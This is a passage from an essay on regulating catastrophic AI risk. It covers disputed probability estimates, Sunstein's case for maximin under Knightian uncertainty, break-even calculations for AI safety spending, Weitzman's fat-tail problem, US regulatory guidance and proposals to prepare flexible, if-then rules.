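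Another answer is that leaving out the probability of catastrophe usually means counting it as zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even subjective estimates are important for setting priorities, particularly when people who built the technology give high ones. But it points out that many experts never say what period their estimates cover, and that "doom" can mean extinction or only a permanent loss of power.

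Narayanan and Kapoor would accept inexpensive measures that are worthwhile under almost any estimate of the risk, and Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on AI is strongest for those same measures. They disagree about policies that would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were 10% but wasteful if it were 0.1%, as a long halt to AI development might be, and a survey can't settle that disagreement.

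### A correction or a guess with decimals?

Multiplying a harm by its probability corrects probability neglect in the narrow sense. Sunstein's Chicago students offered only about twice as much to remove a cancer risk that was ten times higher. In Jones's model, by contrast, raising the risk from 0.01% to 10% raises the budget from nothing to a large part of GDP. Anyone who uses the model has to say how likely the catastrophe is. They also have to say how much good the money would do, which alarming stories about AI seldom mention.

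Availability bias can still re-enter the calculation through the probability estimate, much as the public's errors can re-enter through the price of a life. Lashkari lists it among the biases that may have affected the 2023 survey, along with overconfidence and the wording of the questions. Shulman and Thornley concede that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. If a vivid story leads an expert to say 10% instead of 5%, the calculated benefit of prevention doubles, and nobody has an accident record to correct the estimate.

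Growiec and Prettner show how easily a guess can turn into a precise figure. They divide the path to catastrophe into four questions: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether, if they are right at first, they later go wrong beyond correction. Someone with no idea might answer 50% to each. The chance of catastrophe is then

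0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18.75%

This is close to what several prominent experts say, but it contains no information about AI. If the same person instead listed six things that all had to go wrong and gave each a 50% chance, the answer would be 1.6%.

Large numbers may also persuade officials more than they should. In the survey of local government employees by Spohn and her colleagues, a large effect led people to think the evidence for it was better. A minister who reads that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP may assume that such a large, precise figure comes from data, but it depends on three assumptions about risk and effectiveness that Jones acknowledges are uncertain.

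Still, because Jones wrote those assumptions down, a reader can compare the cost, a year's GDP, with the $25,000 benefit and find the problem in a few minutes. Nobody can check in this way an expert's feeling that the danger is serious. An official would learn more from the whole table of risks and kinds of spending than from its middle cell, because the table shows which beliefs about AI would justify the spending.

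## What can a regulator do when no probability can be defended?

The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley require a probability. In a 2024 article about uncertainty in regulation, Sunstein doubted that anyone could supply one for AI. He asked whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. There are no past cases to count, and he could not see what else would support a number. This is a difficulty for the cognitive argument for cost-benefit analysis, which relies on multiplying a harm by its probability to correct probability neglect. Sunstein still concluded that strong precautions against AI can be reasonable.

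### From risk to pure uncertainty

Sunstein starts from the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that a risk people can measure is quite different from an uncertainty they cannot. *Knightian uncertainty*, as Sunstein uses the term, is a situation in which the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. He places it on a scale:

- *Risk.* We know the outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.
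- *Bounded uncertainty.* We know that the probability lies within some range, such as 1% to 10%, but not where.
- *Pure uncertainty.* We know what could happen, but we can't even give a useful range.
- *Ignorance.* We don't know what could happen.

An agency can often make a decision despite uncertainty if it can put bounds on the benefits. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The agency should go ahead, because the benefits exceed the cost even at the low end of the range. But if a technology brings $900 million in benefits and might also cause any of several disasters of unknown probability, Sunstein thinks break-even analysis can't settle the matter.

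Where AI belongs on the scale is disputed. In the study of 22 people, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried experts put it at 20%. A regulator who trusts that the true probability lies between these estimates faces bounded uncertainty, but one who thinks both groups are guessing has no reason to accept those bounds.

Sunstein rejects the shortcut of treating every possibility as equally likely. He considers it arbitrary, since having no reason to think one possibility likelier than another is not a reason to think they are equally likely. The result also depends on how the regulator divides up the possibilities, as the 50% answers to Growiec and Prettner's questions showed.

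### When should the worst case decide?

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks much better.

Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. First, there are no reliable probabilities. Second, the person choosing cares little about what they might gain by taking the chance. Third, the rejected option could have an outcome they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

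Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty. One is that the rule is trivial under Rawls's conditions. People should obviously pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe, but real precautions cost far more. Sunstein largely agrees and thinks the useful question is whether to follow the rule when it is expensive.

Another objection to maximin is that only someone with unlimited aversion to risk would follow it. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001% chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases in which nobody knows the odds, and the odds in this example are known. The remaining objections are that uncertainty does not exist, which he denies, and that it is rare. He mostly accepts that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but he thinks a few current problems involve it.

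Before following maximin, he therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, we would ban it, but that would be foolish if the country can easily bear the loss. A ban would make sense if the worst case were millions of deaths and the best case were a slightly cheaper product. This comparison is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and it works only if we can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

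Asking the second question also helps a regulator avoid spending everything on one feared catastrophe. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with 20 very bad but survivable dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it spent whatever it took to remove even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address the dangers that are very likely to occur.

AI easily meets Rawls's third condition, and it meets the first if Sunstein is right about the probabilities. It does not clearly meet the second, because people care a great deal about what AI might bring. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His argument therefore suits precautions that preserve most of those gains, such as security at AI companies, much better than it suits a permanent ban. He concludes that strong measures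 are reasonable where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, that they would help us sleep, and that he could accept it if they turned out to be excessive.

### Has Sunstein changed his mind?

Sunstein has spent much of his career criticising people who focus on the worst case. He attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof, because there are usually risks in both acting and not acting. A ban on a new technology may prevent one disaster but allow another that the technology would have stopped.

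The 2024 article is less of a reversal than it seems, because *Probability Neglect* had already made an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for such cases. The 2024 article differs from this earlier work in that he now treats AI as a plausible example and is not very worried about taking too many precautions.

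The exception is still a problem for the cognitive argument. A frightened official may sincerely report that nobody can know how likely a danger is, and ignoring its probability is then allowed. The nuclear staff's analysis of filters shows how this might happen, since they had a probability, distrusted it and recommended the filters anyway. Sunstein notices that two standard examples of dangers suited to maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly dated. But he treats this as a reason to apply the rule carefully, not to doubt it.

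One safeguard would be to make maximin harder to use by requiring an agency to first publish its best attempt at a probability range and explain why it could not narrow that range. Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 20% would give critics a specific claim to challenge.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Phillips-Robins applies this to government. People who take the New York subway to work tomorrow must think the chance of a terrorist attack on it that day is very small, even if they say they can't put a number on it. An official is in the same position, because doing nothing about AI is also a choice.

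Decision theorists support this view with the "Dutch book" argument, which shows how someone with inconsistent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agency acts as if the chance of an AI disaster is 5% when it considers safety rules, but 1% when it considers subsidies for AI. A gambler could sell it a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the disaster happens, then buy back an identical ticket for $1. The agency would lose $4 whether or not the disaster happened. Nobody will offer a government these bets, but the same inconsistency could lead the agency to spend heavily on reducing a risk with one policy and then increase that risk with another for very little gain.

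Stating probabilities makes a conflict between them easier to notice, but it doesn't show that either is right. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that you could get a political scientist to give the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein makes a similar reply to Friedman. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two dogs make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds.

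Phillips-Robins accepts that human estimates are flawed but thinks the remedy is to make better ones, since the same biases affect people who rely on a simple rule like maximin. Maximin also requires numbers if it applies only to realistic threats, because someone has to decide how unlikely a threat must be before it stops being realistic. And no policy removes every chance of a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, so the worst case is the same whatever the government does, and maximin can't help it choose between policies.

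Maximin has a serious problem when applied strictly to AI. If one country stopped developing AI, the worst case would still be a catastrophe caused by AI from elsewhere. Preferring to stop requires believing that stopping makes the catastrophe *less likely*, which is a claim about probability. Sunstein's looser test has less of this problem, but it also requires some reason to think the precaution will work.

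There is therefore a strong case for stating a number, as long as readers can see what it is based on. They can check the figures against the written justification that Phillips-Robins wants alongside them. If a programme appears to be worth trillions but nobody can explain how it would prevent anything, the number is probably wrong.

### A break-even case for AI

Break-even analysis offers a middle way, because the regulator has to judge only whether a probability is above or below some level. Take a $100 billion programme to make advanced AI safer, and count only the 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million each. The loss if everyone died would be

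340 million × $10 million = $3,400 trillion

and the programme would cover its cost if it reduced the chance of that by

$100 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion = 1 in 34,000.

This answers people who think the danger is too unlikely to justify serious spending. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about 41 times the break-even figure, so the programme would need to remove about 1/41 of the risk to break even. On the worried experts' estimate of 20%, it would need to remove about 1/6,800. The comparison is rough, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, yet both groups should think the danger large enough for such a programme to be worth considering.

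The same method is much less favourable to expensive policies. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares AI that assists people with autonomous AI. Forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would make sense only if doing so brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The table applies that range to a US economy of about $31 trillion and also shows ten years of spending at the 1% of GDP that Jones thought was justified in most cases.

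| Policy | Cost | Required cut in the chance of everyone dying |
|---|---|---|
| Safety programme | $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| 1% of GDP for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 1 in 1,100 |
| No autonomous AI until 2045 | $37–87 trillion | 1 in 90 to 1 in 40 |

On the sceptics' figure, the last policy could not break even by preventing extinction, because it would have to remove more risk than they think exists. The worried experts could still support it. Break-even analysis therefore resolves the dispute about the cheap policy but not the one about the expensive policy.

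Even for the cheap policy, someone has to judge what the money would achieve. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports an early 2025 survey of 24 American experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts had little optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. This doesn't show that a $100 billion programme would fail to reduce the risk by 1 in 34,000, but it is a reason not to assume success.

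A reduction of 1 in 34,000 is also so small that almost anyone can claim it. No record could disprove the claim, and the backers of a hundred programmes could each make it and ask for a total of $10 trillion. The agency needs to explain what would go wrong without the programme and how the programme would prevent it. Breaking even also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. The lung disease rule in the earlier example cost $1 million per life saved, and at that rate $100 billion would save 100,000 people. To match that, the AI programme would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 3,400, ten times the break-even figure.

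Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied this kind of reasoning to a wider range of AI disasters in an October 2025 study for RAND, an American research organisation. The study considers what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs, according to RAND's research listing *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*. It covers accidents like those in industry, attacks on the scale of 11 September, and extinction. It uses past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible scenarios that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*).

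Break-even figures are easier to judge at this scale. If an AI failure would cost $10 billion, a defence that costs $100 million a year has to prevent one such failure a century to break even. Engineers can compare that with how often power grids and computer networks have failed for other reasons. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. If they do, regulators will be able to use records of those accidents to estimate some of the probabilities that can't be defended today.

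### When extreme outcomes swamp the sum

Regulators may still learn little about the largest accidents from a record of small ones. Some quantities, such as people's heights, cluster around an average, and extreme values hardly ever occur. Others, such as the death tolls of pandemics, have a "fat tail", meaning that the probability falls slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. The few worst pandemics therefore cause most of the deaths.

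The economist Martin Weitzman showed, using climate change as his example, that fat tails can make a cost-benefit analysis unworkable. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. The evidence doesn't show whether the tail is thin, with most of that 5% lying just above five degrees, or fat, with an over 1% chance of more than ten degrees.

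Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with the standard assumption that losing money hurts more the poorer you are. Suppose satisfaction is −1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today (the θ = 2 case from Growiec and Prettner's calculations). Halving consumption then lowers satisfaction by 1, and halving it again brings the total loss to 3. In the table, each further halving is half as likely as the one before if the tail is fat, and a quarter as likely if it is thin.

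| Consumption falls to | Loss of satisfaction | Fat tail: chance | Chance × loss | Thin tail: chance | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.015 | 0.25% | 0.008 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.25% | 0.018 | 0.06% | 0.004 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.125% | 0.019 | 0.02% | 0.002 |

With the thin tail, later rows add less and less, and the total settles at about 0.027. With the fat tail, every new row adds almost 0.02, so the total grows without limit. The expected loss is then infinite, and the analysis implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the danger even slightly.

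William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the loss of satisfaction grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition hard to believe because it implies that people would pay almost any price to avoid the tiniest chance of extinction. Their low spending on asteroids shows that they wouldn't. He also pointed out that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.

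Nordhaus is right that the infinite result depends on an implausible assumption, since extinction is terrible but not infinitely bad. Putting a limit on the loss removes the infinity, but as Phillips-Robins notes, the answer then depends heavily on where one puts the limit. The total in the fat-tailed table is 0.18 if the table stops after ten halvings and 0.38 if it stops after twenty. An analyst can therefore double the expected loss by changing an assumption about outcomes so extreme that nobody has evidence about them.

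The $3,400 trillion in the AI example is a limit of this kind, since it counts only living Americans, at $10 million each. Including everyone who might be born in the future would make it vastly larger and push the break-even probability close to zero. Any proposal with some imaginable link to human survival would then beat a programme certain to save thousands of people from air pollution. Phillips-Robins calls this problem fanaticism and suggests a partial defence. Most policies have modest effects, so readers should doubt a rough calculation that shows one saving billions of lives. The larger and less certain the claimed benefit, the less weight the estimate deserves compared with what we know about policies in general.

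### What the official guidance advises

American agencies have only general advice on these problems. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify important effects. It also requires a formal analysis of probabilities for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. An agency that lacks data may include deferring the decision among its alternatives, but the circular warns that delay and further research have costs. Phillips-Robins proposed adding a discussion of catastrophic and existential risks.

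The 2023 revision partly addressed this. According to LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on the draft, a footnote encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft also acknowledged that postponing action may be especially costly when a harm is irreversible, and it mentioned "real options" analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open. LawAI welcomed these additions but thought them too limited, because most of the advice on what to do when models disagree was in another footnote, and because analysts were to count effects that were "important" and "likely", which might exclude an unlikely catastrophe. The whole revision was then withdrawn under Trump's order.

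A decision to wait also has a break-even point. Suppose strict limits on AI would cost $340 billion a year and eliminate the danger of extinction while they lasted. Waiting a year to learn more would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction becoming unavoidable during that year was below 1 in 10,000 ($340 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion). Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes an agency want to wait also makes it hard to calculate whether waiting is wise. Whether it is wise depends largely on whether clear warning signs would appear before AI became dangerous and whether the government could respond in time.

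### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to use the waiting time to prepare. They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody can yet say what the dangers will be or which rules would help. Governments should therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums on being able to regulate well later. The measures they recommend include:

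- making AI companies report test results and security measures to the government, and publish less sensitive information;
- protecting employees who warn officials about serious dangers;
- paying for government and independent experts to test models;
- letting agencies update definitions, so that a law does not become obsolete.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows why it matters how quickly a rule can be changed. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature.

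Winter and Bullock reject the precautionary principle for AI partly because the benefits could be as extreme as the risks. Advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A ban in democracies would leave the research to authoritarian states. They also doubt that governments can predict a technology well enough to write detailed rules early. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

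They argue that even if there is a 95% chance the spending is wasted, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over. This is an implicit calculation, and its conclusion doesn't follow from the 5% alone. If the $100 billion programme has a 5% chance of working, it must cut the risk by 1 in 1,700 when it does work just to break even, and by more than half to be worth a thousand times its cost. The argument is a poor reason to spend "an almost unlimited amount", but a strong one for measures that cost little, such as a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

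Others recommend similar preparation. CNAS (2025), a think tank, wants the US government to get better at detecting AI risks, adjusting policy quickly and responding to incidents, without overregulating. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* looks for measures that cost little or are useful even if the feared danger never arrives. Such measures pass a cost-benefit test at almost any probability of that danger, so officials can adopt them without settling on an estimate.

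Preparation may also reduce the damage from a scare. The think tank IFP worries that a political backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. President Bush signed the train control law 34 days after the Chatsworth crash. Officials who already had test results and a draft response would have a better chance of influencing a law written that quickly, though the FRA's experience suggests that they might still fail.

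Waiting also has risks. Winter and Bullock warn that early rules are hard to undo, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that early choices about a technology's design can be just as lasting. A government that waits leaves those choices to companies and may find them hard to reverse. It may also keep postponing action because each year without a catastrophe feels reassuring, even though such a year is almost no evidence of safety.

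"If-then" rules, which Winter and Bullock mention as one kind of flexible regulation, could help a regulator who can't defend any probability. The government decides in advance that a stricter rule will take effect if something specific happens, such as tests showing that a model can carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Officials choose the response before an event makes headlines, and they can't delay it afterwards without saying so. They can write such a rule without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, but they have to decide which test result would be alarming enough to trigger it, and the test has to detect the danger while there is still time to act.
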